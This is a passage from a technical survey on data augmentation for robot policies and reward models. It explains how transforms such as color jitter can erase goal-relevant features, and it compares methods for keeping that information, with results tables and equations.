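3. **Check the test scenes.** Balance the colors across positions, sizes and lighting. Then train a classifier to predict the tray from gray images of the scenes before the robot moves. Accuracy well above 50% means that brightness or another cue gives away the answer.
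4. **Train matched policies.** Use several runs with the suspect transform and several without it.
5. **Swap the colors.** Give each policy pairs of images that differ only in the part's color. Count changes from red to blue separately from changes the other way, and recolor the table as a control.
6. **Run the robot.** Record right tray, wrong tray and no delivery. In 40 deliveries, a guessing policy gets 27 or more right about 2% of the time, so 27 is evidence that the policy uses color, though a useful sorter should get nearly all of them right.
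7. **Test the reward separately.** Score recordings that differ only in the part's color, so that one delivery is right and the other wrong. Check the loss against human disagreement, and check the difference in score as well.
8. **Find the cause of any failure.** Remove the remaining transforms one at a time, then in pairs, and repeat steps 5 to 7 after each retraining.

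## Ways to keep the goal's information while augmenting

Once the tests have identified a harmful transform, the simplest remedy is to drop it, but this removes its protection against new lighting or backgrounds. Earlier sections described ways to keep part of that protection, such as fixing hue while varying brightness, relabeling mirrored data, and using a symmetric policy only where the symmetry holds. The methods below are more selective about which examples, pixels, features or stages of training a transform affects. Each relies on a signal of what the goal depends on, such as a word in the instruction or a change in reward, and can fail without it.

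### Skipping a transform when the text names its feature

In *Augment the Pairs*, Yi, Uzkent and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find the objects in a photograph that its caption mentions. They skipped color jitter whenever the caption contained a color word, because recoloring the photograph can make a phrase such as "the red car" false. Deleting "red" from the caption would not help, because "the car" may also fit other cars that the correct answer leaves out.

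They compared two rules for horizontal flips. One skips the flip if the caption contains "left" or "right". The other flips the image and swaps the words, using a list that includes variants such as "leftmost". The table gives average precision, a measure of how accurately the network locates the objects, on three collections of captioned images.

| Training | Flickr30k | Referring expressions | GQA |
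|---|---|---|---|
| Without these transforms | 32.2 | 27.3 | 19.6 |
| Color jitter, skipped for color words | 32.4 | 29.6 | 20.2 |
| Flips, skipped for side words | 34.0 | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| Flips, with side words swapped | 34.8 | 34.0 | 21.4 |

Swapping the words helped most on the referring-expression data, which supplied most of the keyword list. The gains from color jitter were small, which Yi and colleagues attribute to their rule often skipping it, since about 49% of the training captions contain a color word. They did not train a network that applied jitter or flips regardless of the caption, so the table doesn't show how much damage the rules prevented.

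In the two-ball task, every instruction names a color, so this rule would switch off color jitter completely. The policy would then be as fragile under colored light as the one trained on the original images. Keeping the hue fixed and varying the brightness would suit that task better.

The rule does more harm when the text doesn't state the cue. "Pick the ripe tomatoes" contains no color word, but the right action depends on color. The rule would recolor the tomatoes and keep the recorded action, which trains the policy to ignore ripeness. A language model could probably recognize that "ripe" implies a color, but it could not detect a factory's unwritten convention that parts with a yellow tag are defective. Some policies and reward models also receive no text.

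### Recoloring only selected objects

For the kitchen robot that must ignore a pot's color but obey a stove light, *RoboMP-DINOv2* restricts color randomization to masks that cover selected objects:

$$\tilde I=(1-M)\odot I+M\odot a,\qquad a\sim U([0,1]^3).$$

Here, I is the image, M is 1 inside the selected objects and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and a is a single random color. The simulator supplies the masks during training. At test time, a detector and a segmentation model find the objects from a text query.

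In the stove-light task, a green light means the robot should take the pot off the stove, and a red light means it should put butter into the pot. The policy succeeded in 88% of trials with the green light and 71% with the red one. A policy trained with color randomization over the whole image succeeded in 25% and 19%, respectively.

The two policies also used different image encoders, so masking the augmentation can't explain the whole difference in their scores. The comparison policy was weak in general, averaging 19.1% on seven other tasks with recolored objects where no light mattered, compared with 72.5% for the full system. Its low scores at the stove could therefore come from trouble with recolored objects rather than an inability to see the light. Counting how often each policy carried out the other light's task would have helped to separate the two explanations.

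A cleaner comparison used one encoder with both kinds of augmentation, in cluttered scenes with recolored objects. Restricting the randomization to the masks raised success from 0% to 14% on stacking with two arms, from 2% to 8% on placing a cube, and from 0% to 34% on pulling with a tool. The paper's text gives averages of 1% and 11% for the same comparison, which don't match those figures but also show an improvement. Masking the randomization evidently helped, but none of these tasks depends on a color outside the masks, so they don't test whether masking preserves such a cue.

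The method would itself erase a goal defined by the color of a masked object. If the masks covered both balls in the two-ball task, every training image would show them in the same flat color. This is more destructive than a hue shift, which preserves the angle between the two hues. The policy could still get the color information indirectly if the detector's query were "red ball", because the mask would then mark the correct ball. But the detector would be judging the color, and a policy that had learned to ignore the balls' colors could not correct the detector's mistakes.

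### Separate transforms for crops and backgrounds

*Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (Hattori, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents DRAIL, a method that covers the background with fractal patterns and applies a transform designed for the task to the relevant region. A person marks that region in the first frame of each demonstration, and software tracks it through the rest.

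The team tested DRAIL on a real robot arm with artificial tomatoes and carrots and with real lettuce. The tomato test used new colors, and the carrot test added a second carrot to the pot. In the lettuce task, the robot had to move to the leaf with the largest defect. The table gives success rates in these unfamiliar scenes, based on 20 trials per entry for tomatoes and carrots and 15 for lettuce.

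| Task | Change to the relevant region | Both regions altered | Relevant region only | Background only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a tomato | Recolor it yellow-green or orange | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Pull out the marked carrot | Paste extra leaves into the pot | 95% | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| Choose the damaged lettuce leaf | Paste in leaves with little or no damage | 80% | 67% | 53% | 47% |

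The lettuce transform varies an image without changing the right action. It pastes in healthier leaves, but the most damaged leaf stays the most damaged, so the recorded movement is still correct. The evidence that it helped is modest, since the 80% and 47% success rates are only 12 and 7 successes out of 15.

The tomato transform is safe only because the robot's job was to grasp tomatoes of any color. On a real plant, a yellow-green tomato may be unripe, and a robot trained on these images would probably pick it, so the invariance to color would be harmful. The tomato result also overstates how well the policy handles new colors, because orange appeared in both training and testing. Hattori and colleagues choose the regions and transforms by hand and leave an automatic search for future work.

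### Protecting the pixels the policy uses

In *Don't Touch What Matters*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022) avoid hand-chosen regions by measuring which pixels affect the agent's current policy. Their method, TLDA, blurs a small patch centered on location (i, j) and computes the sensitivity

$$K_{ij}=\frac{D\big(\pi(\cdot|o_{ij}),\,\pi(\cdot|o)\big)}{d(o_{ij},o)},$$

where o is the original image, o_ij the image with the blurred patch, D the change in the policy's output, and d the change in the image. To save time, the team tests only every fifth pixel. Locations with a sensitivity at or above the image's average keep their original pixels, and the rest receive a strong transform, such as a random filter or a blended-in photograph. The critic trains on both the original and the partly transformed image, with the same target value for each.

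In the driving simulator CARLA, the TLDA agent drove 100 meters in 52% of episodes under the training weather, against 49% for SVEA, an earlier method that gives augmented images only to the critic. Under four unfamiliar kinds of weather, success rates ranged from 7.6% to 18% for TLDA and from 1.2% to 8.8% for SVEA. The choice of which pixels to protect seems to matter, because protecting random patches instead of sensitive ones hurt training on some tasks.

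TLDA's weakness is that sensitivity shows what the policy uses now, which may not be what the task requires. Suppose an agent hasn't yet learned that a signal light matters. Blurring the light doesn't change its actions, so TLDA lets the transform recolor the light while the target value stays the same. This trains the critic to ignore the light, which helps keep the policy's sensitivity to it low. The agent may still learn the cue from the original images, but the augmentation makes this harder. Conversely, if the policy wrongly relies on something in the background, TLDA protects that feature.

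A cue that the policy has partly learned can also fall below the threshold. Suppose 10 of 100 tested locations lie on the robot's arm and have a sensitivity of 1, two lie on the light with a sensitivity of 0.1, and the other 88 have a sensitivity of 0.01. The average is about 0.11, so the light is not protected even though it is ten times as influential as the background. Blurring is also a poor test for color because it barely changes the middle of a large, evenly colored object. The measured sensitivity there can be close to zero even if the policy depends on that color.

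*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin et al., 2024) learns a mask from the reward. A small network multiplies each pixel by a factor between 0 and 1 before the image reaches the actor and critic. This network trains on the critic's loss, so hiding a pixel that helps predict future reward raises the loss. Random augmentation keeps changing the irrelevant pixels, so hiding them lowers it.

Reward is a more direct signal than the policy's current sensitivity, but a cue that matters in few episodes adds little to the loss. The paper's definition of a distraction is also too permissive, because it covers any pixel that can be set to anything without changing the best policy or its value. If a light consists of nine red pixels, changing any one of them leaves eight showing the color. Each pixel could then count as a distraction, although hiding all nine would remove the signal. The training procedure doesn't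 apply this definition pixel by pixel, so it can still learn to keep the light visible.

### Separate features for each transform

Augmentation can also remove information before policy training begins. In contrastive learning, a network learns image features without labels by assigning similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. The features tend to lose information about whatever the alterations change.

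Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, proposed leave-one-out contrastive learning to prevent this. On top of a shared network, they train one set of features to ignore every transform, plus one set for each transform that stays sensitive to it and ignores the others. To train the color-sensitive set, they match copies that have the same color change but different rotations, and separate copies that have different color changes. For transform i, the loss is

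$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n}e^{q\cdot k_j/\tau}+\sum_{k^-}e^{q\cdot k^-/\tau}},$$

where q contains the features of one altered copy and k₀ to kₙ those of other copies of the same image. Only kᵢ comes from a copy with the same setting of transform i. The features k⁻ belong to other images, and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The shared network has to retain information about every transform to keep all these losses low.

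The team tested whether a simple classifier could use the shared network's features to tell which of four rotations had been applied to a photograph. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. A second classifier named the main object.

| Training | Orientation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| Contrastive, with rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| Leave-one-out, with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

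Rotating both copies by the same angle in ordinary contrastive learning gave only 45.5% on orientation, so matching the angles within each pair was not enough to preserve orientation information.

Color-sensitive features helped in a test with 1,010 species of plants and animals. A classifier that used only the fully invariant features reached 38.5% accuracy. Adding the color-sensitive features raised this to 42.9%, though some of the gain may come from having more features. With all the feature sets, accuracy reached 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for an ordinary contrastive network with the same transforms and number of feature sets.

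Music is a more direct test because common audio transforms change properties people want to measure. Pitch shifting changes a recording's key, and time stretching changes its tempo. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (Guinot, Quinton and Fazekas, 2024) adapted the method to recordings and compared it with ordinary contrastive training.

| Training | Key accuracy | Tempo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither transform | 57.4% | 70.4% |
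| Pitch shifting, ordinary | 16.7% | 72.1% |
| Pitch shifting, separated features | 38.9% | 71.3% |
| Time stretching, ordinary | 64.7% | 36.0% |
| Time stretching, separated features | 60.0% | 71.2% |

Separated features restored all of the lost tempo accuracy but only about half of the lost key accuracy. The separation was also incomplete, since in a larger version of the model, the features trained to ignore both transforms still scored 39.0% on key, close to the 43.0% for the pitch-sensitive features. If a designer knows that a robot will need to recognize a particular property, leaving out the transform that alters it may still be the better choice.

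These methods preserve information, but a policy may still ignore it, as the color-blind ball-picker did. A policy trained on separated features can learn to ignore the color-sensitive set if the designer shifts the hue of its training images. The policy therefore needs task data that links the original colors to the right actions. Neither study trained a robot policy or a reward model.

### Choosing transforms by training return

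Another option is to try several transforms and keep the ones that work. UCB-DrAC, one of the methods that Raileanu and colleagues propose, does this while the agent trains. Before update t, it picks the transform f with the highest value of

$$Q_t(f)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}}.$$

Q_t(f) is the average return, or total reward per episode, after the most recent updates that used f. N_t(f) is the number of times the method has picked f, and c determines how readily it retries transforms it has rarely used. The average excludes old returns because the agent's performance changes during training.

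On 16 video games with eight transforms to choose from, UCB-DrAC's average test score was 140% of plain PPO's. DrAC with the best transform for each game reached 138%, and choosing at random reached 103%. Return is evidently a useful guide in these games, where the reward is correct and the training and test levels have the same rules. Elsewhere it can miss a harmful invariance for several reasons:

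- The training scenes may not require the feature, for example if red parts always arrive on the left.
- The reward may have the same flaw, like the learned reward that gave full marks for a delivery to either tray.
- The feature may matter too rarely. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes, and color-blindness costs it one percentage point because color decides 2% of them. A designer would need about 7,200 episodes per transform for that difference to be twice its standard error. A short window of recent returns is unlikely to contain that many.
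- Effects carry over between updates. A policy still reflects the transforms from earlier updates, so the method may credit or blame the wrong one.

Training return can also undervalue a useful transform. If every training level has the same background, learning to ignore backgrounds brings no immediate reward.

### Augmenting after training

In *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ko and Ok (2021) address this problem by postponing augmentation. They first train a policy π_old with reinforcement learning, then adjust a copy π to minimize

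$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o))+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|f(o)))\big].$$

The term with the original image o preserves the trained behavior, and the term with the transformed image f(o) teaches the same behavior there.

The best time to augment depends on the game. In Heist, where the player collects keys to open locks, plain PPO scored 9.2 on the training levels. Crops and color changes during training lowered this to 4.9, but applying them afterward left it at 9.1 and raised the score on unfamiliar backgrounds from 5.2 to 7.1. In Chaser, a maze game, crops improved learning when applied throughout training. When crops were used only at the start, the agent lost much of their benefit once they stopped.

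For cases where the designer doesn't know the best timing, Ko and Ok combine the two stages. During reinforcement learning, a selector like UCB-DrAC's, with the added option of no augmentation, picks a transform based on return. After training, the method applies all the transforms, even any that the selector had rejected, so a hue shift that lowered the return because the agent needed color would still be applied.

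The term for original images limits how much color information the policy loses. In the single-light example, with shifts to any of twelve hues and equal weight on original and recolored images, a policy that fit the data perfectly would still give the correct action a probability of 0.93 when the light had its original red or green. It would have to guess for the ten other hues, because a recolored red light and a recolored green one look the same. Colored lighting could give a real signal one of those hues, and the policy would have to guess then too.

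Ko and Ok tested a deliberately wrong transform that turns the whole image black. In Heist, it lowered the score from 9.2 to 6.7 when applied during training and to 8.6 when applied afterward. This is an easier case than recoloring a signal because a black image never occurs in the game, so a policy can respond to it in any way without changing its behavior on real images.

### Learning the range from labels

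*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, the source of the earlier rotated-6 example, presents Augerino, a method that learns how widely to vary each transform. It draws transforms from an adjustable range and trains that range together with the network's weights. The loss rises when transformed inputs conflict with their labels, and a small bonus favors wider ranges. Without the bonus, training would tend to leave the range narrow, because a network can often fit its training data without any invariance.

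The signal light example shows when this approach could find a safe hue range. If the hue shifts by up to θ degrees either way, the lowest possible loss is zero until θ reaches 60, then rises to 0.69 nats at 180 degrees, where the range covers the whole color wheel. If the bonus is 0.005 nats per degree, widening the range from 60 to 180 degrees would add 0.60 nats to the bonus and 0.69 nats to the loss. The best range therefore stops at 60 degrees, and the network can still tell red from green.

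But if color decides only 2% of the training examples, using the full range of hues raises the average loss by just 0.014 nats, and the same bonus widens the range to the whole color wheel. A smaller bonus would prevent this, but to choose it the designer would have to know how rarely color matters. If the training data contained only red lights, even the smallest bonus would widen the range fully, because the labels would never conflict.

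## How far to trust a designer's assumptions

The methods above can fail when nothing in the training data shows whether a feature matters, for example when every cube the robot has seen is red. A designer who doesn't augment still makes assumptions, because the architecture, the camera and the choice of demonstrations also push the agent toward one interpretation of the goal.

A correct assumption can also help more than extra data. Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, trained an agent to reach a goal on a flat surface. They doubled its data by adding copies of its experience, either with the agent moved to a random position or with the agent and goal rotated together. Both kinds of copy helped more than an equal amount of extra real experience, and the random moves helped nearly as much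 as eight times that amount. The copies probably helped by covering positions that the agent's policy rarely visited.

The augmented copies in Corrado and Hanna's study show situations that could occur in the task. The study excludes image transforms such as recoloring, which can produce observations the simulator never would. The result therefore supports trusting a designer who knows the task's geometry more than it supports trusting one who recolors photographs and keeps the old labels.

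### False symmetries that helped

Even an inaccurate symmetry can help. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) gave networks two images of three colored ducks. The networks had to identify how far the ducks had turned between the images, in multiples of 45 degrees. One network was built to give the same answer when both images were rotated together, which is correct if the camera looks straight down.

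The team then broke this symmetry in several ways. In all but one, rotating an image produced one that never occurs in the data, and the symmetric network still beat an ordinary one, especially with few training examples. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies of the images closed most of the gap.

The exception reversed the sign of the answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Rotating the scene can change which duck is on the left, so the correct answer was no longer invariant to rotation. Two of the eight possible answers, 0 and 180 degrees, are the same with either sign. For the other six, an invariant network can be right only half the time, which limits its accuracy to 2/8 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5%. The invariant network's measured accuracy matched this limit. The ordinary network exceeded it, but training on rotated copies now made the ordinary network worse.

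Reinforcement learning gave similar results. In five simulated robot-arm tasks, such as picking up a block and opening a drawer, a fixed camera viewed the table at an angle. Rotating an image taken at an angle doesn't produce the view of a rotated scene, yet a symmetric agent outperformed all four alternatives. In a separate test, its performance fell as the camera moved down from directly overhead, most sharply between 30 and 15 degrees. On seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a symmetric version of DrQ-v2 learned faster than the original, although the floor pattern and the stars in the background broke the symmetry.

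Wang and colleagues then made the symmetry conflict with the task. At every step, the simulator mirrored the camera image left to right and top to bottom, each with probability one half, but the correct movement stayed the same. The symmetric agent barely learned, while an ordinary agent still learned a useful policy.

The symmetric network must reverse its horizontal movement whenever the image is mirrored, so it minimizes squared error by not moving horizontally at all, like the arm that averaged left and right. An ordinary network can learn to recognize a mirrored image, perhaps from the slant of the table, and move the same way for both images.

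The outcome depended on whether the transformed images also occurred in the task with a different correct answer. A designer can judge a hue shift the same way. Recolored images don't occur in the one-ball task, but in the two-ball task they can resemble real scenes that call for a different action. Even transformed images that don't occur in the data can cause harm, as the later task with the gray shades showed.

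### Augmentations that damage labels

Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, go further and argue that an augmentation can improve general-purpose features even when it destroys information a later task needs. They point out that researchers who wanted features to ignore hue could convert every image to gray. In practice, researchers shift hues at random, which leaves some color information for the network to learn.

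The team tested the idea in contrastive learning. They took small photographs and overlaid each with either a shape, four copies of a digit, or four copies of a letter. They compared standard augmentations, including crops and color changes, with those from Viewmaker, a network that learns to alter images, within a fixed limit, to make two altered copies as hard as possible to match. Viewmaker often drew over the overlay, which made a digit unreadable in some copies and left it clear in others. The team then trained one simple classifier on the learned features to name the object in the photograph, and another to name the overlay.

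| Overlay | Object, Viewmaker | Object, standard | Overlay, Viewmaker | Overlay, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 79.8% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Digit | 69.3% | 58.8% | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| Letter | 71.9% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 94.1% |

On photographs without an overlay, the standard augmentations did slightly better (86.2% against 84.5%), so Viewmaker's advantage comes from learning two things at once. Its advantage was larger for sound. On recordings of spoken digits over background noise, features trained with Viewmaker identified the digit 60.8% of the time and the type of noise 97.0% of the time. One standard method scored 10.1% on the digits, which is chance, although it reached 97.0% without background noise.

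Tamkin and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model. Let u and v be two altered copies of one input, and let the unit vector μₖ be the direction of feature k. The copies agree on that feature to a degree αₖ between 0 and 1:

$$v_k^{\top}\mu_k=\alpha_k\,u_k^{\top}\mu_k+\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;\xi,$$

where ξ is random noise. If one feature agrees almost perfectly, the network can match copies using that feature alone, and learns the others slowly. Adding noise to the easy feature lowers its αₖ and can speed up the learning of the rest.

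Only part of this applies to training for one fixed goal. The benefit comes from keeping an easy feature from crowding out others, which is useful if the easy feature is a shortcut. For example, if red parts usually arrive on the left, varying their position during training should make a sorting robot rely more on color. Randomizing their color would instead strengthen the shortcut.

The experiments also trained the classifiers on correctly labeled examples, in which the overlay was often still readable. A policy trained entirely on recolored images has no such examples to correct it. The benefit isn't automatic in contrastive learning either. When Xiao and colleagues trained with rotated photographs, the learned features lost much of their information about orientation. Feature Dropout therefore supports tolerating some label damage when pretraining an image encoder for many uses, but it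 gives little support for randomizing the feature that defines a policy's only task.

### Why data can't correct an exact invariance

The main argument against trust concerns what happens when the designer is wrong. In Bayesian terms, a learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis h and updates it on data D:

$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}.$$

If a hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h) of zero, its posterior probability P(h | D) is zero whatever the data D. A network with a built-in hue invariance amounts to a prior that gives zero probability to every function that depends on hue. If the right function depends on hue, the network can't learn it from any number of examples.

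Data can overcome a small prior probability, but not a prior of zero. In the earlier comparisons, people choose the red goal over the blue one 90% of the time. Suppose a learner initially considers this preference a million times less likely than indifference to color. Each comparison favors the true hypothesis by 0.368 nats on average, and the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the two hypotheses become equally likely after about 38 comparisons. After about 75, the odds are a million to one in favor of the truth.

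A penalty can behave like such a prior only if its total strength stays fixed as data accumulate. Suppose the designer adds d² once to the summed loss over all comparisons, where d is the red goal's lead in reward. The lead is 0.92 with 10 comparisons, 1.84 with 100, and 2.15 with 1,000, which is close to the correct 2.20. If the designer instead adds 0.1d² for every comparison, the lead stays at 0.92 however much data they collect.

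Augmentation resembles the second kind of penalty. The designer usually transforms new examples in the same way as old ones, so collecting more data doesn't weaken the assumption. Evidence can still outweigh the assumption if the range of hue shifts is narrow, many images keep their original colors, or the designer later trains on unaltered data.

Defenders of built-in symmetry can fairly reply that the designer is free to replace the network, and that an exact symmetry is easy to state and therefore to check. But correcting the mistake then depends on a person noticing the failure, and on tests that include a task where the feature matters.

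### Goals that arrive after training

A designer who knows the goal can check an assumption against it. Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues (2024) do this in *RoCoDA*, a system that expands small sets of robot demonstrations. It moves objects and adjusts the recorded actions to match, swaps in different states for objects that don't affect the current step, and applies ordinary image transforms. The team lists "hue invariance" among its assumptions but warns that color jitter "cannot be used when colors are relevant to the task".

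In one of the tasks, putting a container of tomato sauce in a basket, color jitter alone greatly increased the success rate.

| Training | Familiar scenes | New textures | New distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 76.3% | 64.0% | 22.3% |
| Color jitter alone | 96.0% | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| RoCoDA without image transforms | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Full RoCoDA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

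The last two rows are identical, so the color assumption added nothing measurable once the system also moved and swapped objects. In another task, the robot had to stack three blocks in an order set by their colors. Ameperosa and colleagues left color jitter out of this task, and RoCoDA succeeded in 71.3% of trials. They report no stacking run with jitter, so we don't know how much it would have hurt performance.

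The team could drop the assumption because they chose the task before training. The maker of a general-purpose robot usually trains it before knowing what its owner will ask for. Suppose color is irrelevant to 95% of the goals that owners set. Among owners who each give their robot 20 independent goals, about 64% will set at least one for which color matters, so the assumption that color is irrelevant would be wrong at least once for most of them.

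Two owners can also give the same instruction and mean different things. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu et al., 2023) describes a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs that encounters a glass one. Material is irrelevant to "get my mug" if the owner thinks of the glass one as a mug, but it is part of the goal if the owner thinks of it as a cup. Inspecting the training images in advance could not reveal which the owner has in mind.

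Owners can fine-tune the robot on their own tasks. This works best if the pretrained network still encodes the feature, as SmolVLA's frozen image encoder probably did. The owner must also realize that a feature is missing and supply examples in which it matters.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A robot could help by detecting that a person's behavior doesn't fit anything in its model. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built such a detector. Their robot assumes that people choose a movement **x** with probability

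$$P(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\mathbf{x})},$$

where Φ lists the features in the robot's model, such as distance from a laptop, and θ gives the weight of each feature in the cost. The number β measures how consistently the person seems to keep that cost low. Most methods fix β in advance. This one estimates it together with θ, and a low β for every possible θ suggests that a feature is missing.

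Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the team asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right goal. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model didn't cover, confidence was low for every goal.

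The detector failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some movements that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered.

A color-blind robot has the same weakness. Suppose its model includes only whether a tray is on the left or the right, and a person always uses the red tray. If red is on the left half the time, the person seems to choose at random, and the best estimate of β is 0. If red is on the left 80% of the time and the two sides differ in reward by one unit, the estimate rises to log 4 (about 1.39). If red is always on the left, the estimate grows without limit, and the robot is most confident that the person is choosing by side, though they are still choosing by color.

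Detection did prevent some damage. In a further study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it as it worked. Estimating β made no significant difference when the model covered what they were correcting. When it didn't, estimating β significantly reduced the final error, mainly because the robot stopped changing unrelated parts of its behavior, though the robot still didn't learn what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a richer model can explain more inputs by accident, so it may need much more human input before the misfit shows.

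Mathematical work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, gives a more general reason for caution. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person whose true reward R* leads to behavior g(R*), and a learner that assumes a different link f between reward and behavior. The learner settles on a reward R_h that satisfies

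$$f(R_h)=g(R^*).$$

If f is wrong, R_h can differ from R* even with unlimited data. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures this difference and concludes that a very mild error in f can cause a very large error in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that nobody can expect to remove such errors completely, because a full account of how preferences lead to behavior would have to settle many of the main questions of psychology.

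These results concern errors in the model of the person, but a harmful invariance wrongly restricts the rewards the learner can represent. The 2024 sensitivity analysis assumes that the learner can represent the true reward, which is false if the learner is color-blind and the reward depends on color. It also assumes that the learner never observes behavior its model rules out. If the model allows no noise, a person who follows the red tray from side to side violates that assumption. If the model allows noise, the learner can treat the same behavior as carelessness, and each kind of error then makes the other harder to detect.

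### Asking people which features matter

A designer can ask the person who sets the goal which features matter, instead of waiting for a misfit. But people are poor at guessing which feature made a robot fail. In a pilot study by Peng and colleagues, five people watched a simulated arm fail and tried to name the relevant features without help, and none did better than chance.

Their method therefore shows people a counterfactual. After a failure, the user demonstrates the task once. A program then searches for the smallest change to the scene, such as a different color for one object, that makes the existing policy act as the user did. The user sees the failure next to the success in the altered scene and says whether the changed feature should matter. If not, the method copies the demonstration with many versions of that feature and fine-tunes the policy on the copies. Otherwise, it doesn't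 vary the feature.

Twenty people each answered questions about 12 tasks, giving 240 responses across three simulated environments. They identified the cause of failure significantly more accurately with counterfactuals than without, most clearly in the environment with 29 shapes and 81 colors. When a feature mattered to the assigned goal, they correctly rejected the proposed invariance to it 79% of the time.

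In about one case in five, the method could still train a harmful invariance with the user's approval. Taking the majority of three independent answers would raise accuracy from 79% to about 89%. But three people may want different things, so the designer would have to ask the same person three times, and that person might repeat the same mistake.

The user provides only one demonstration and one judgment per failure, and in the study a program generated the demonstrations. The designer has more to do, because the method needs a list of features that might vary and an image editor that can change each one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that both may be hard to obtain for a cluttered real scene. They also searched the possible changes by brute force, which could take too long with a longer list.

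Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, avoid the list of features by asking about similarity. A person watches three robot movements and picks the two that are most alike. If A and P are the chosen pair and N is the odd one out, the network learns features φ that lower

$$\max\big(\lVert\phi(A)-\phi(P)\rVert^2-\lVert\phi(A)-\phi(N)\rVert^2+m,\;0\big),$$

where m is the margin by which the odd one out should be further away. This is a form of contrastive learning in which people, rather than a designer's transforms, decide what counts as the same. The robot then learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons, using these features.

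The method needs people to answer many similarity questions. On a simulated robot arm, 100 questions were too few to be useful, and the clearest gains came with 1,000. In the user study, 10 people answered 100 similarity questions each, and the team pooled the answers to train one set of features. Each person then answered 100 questions about their own preferences. The learned features predicted the two relevant quantities, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, twice as well as features from an untrained network. They worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers the team had left out of training, so a designer could divide the questions among many users.

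The simulations also showed that networks first trained on other people's preferences often did worse on new preferences than untrained networks. Bobu and colleagues conclude that starting with the wrong bias can be worse than starting with none. This supports the case against guessing during pretraining which features will be relevant.

Similarity answers also have weaknesses. The researchers told participants which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show that people would reveal their preferences unprompted. Some participants found it hard to weigh one feature against the other. Which two movements a person judges most similar also depends on the third. Compared with a robot dropping a part on the floor, deliveries to a red tray and a blue tray look alike, and the loss pulls their features together even if only one delivery is right.

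With both methods, users can judge only the differences that someone shows them. If color is missing from Peng and colleagues' list, no counterfactual will vary color. Similarity questions have the same limit: if every movement shown ends at a red tray, the answers won't reveal whether a blue tray would do, however many are collected.
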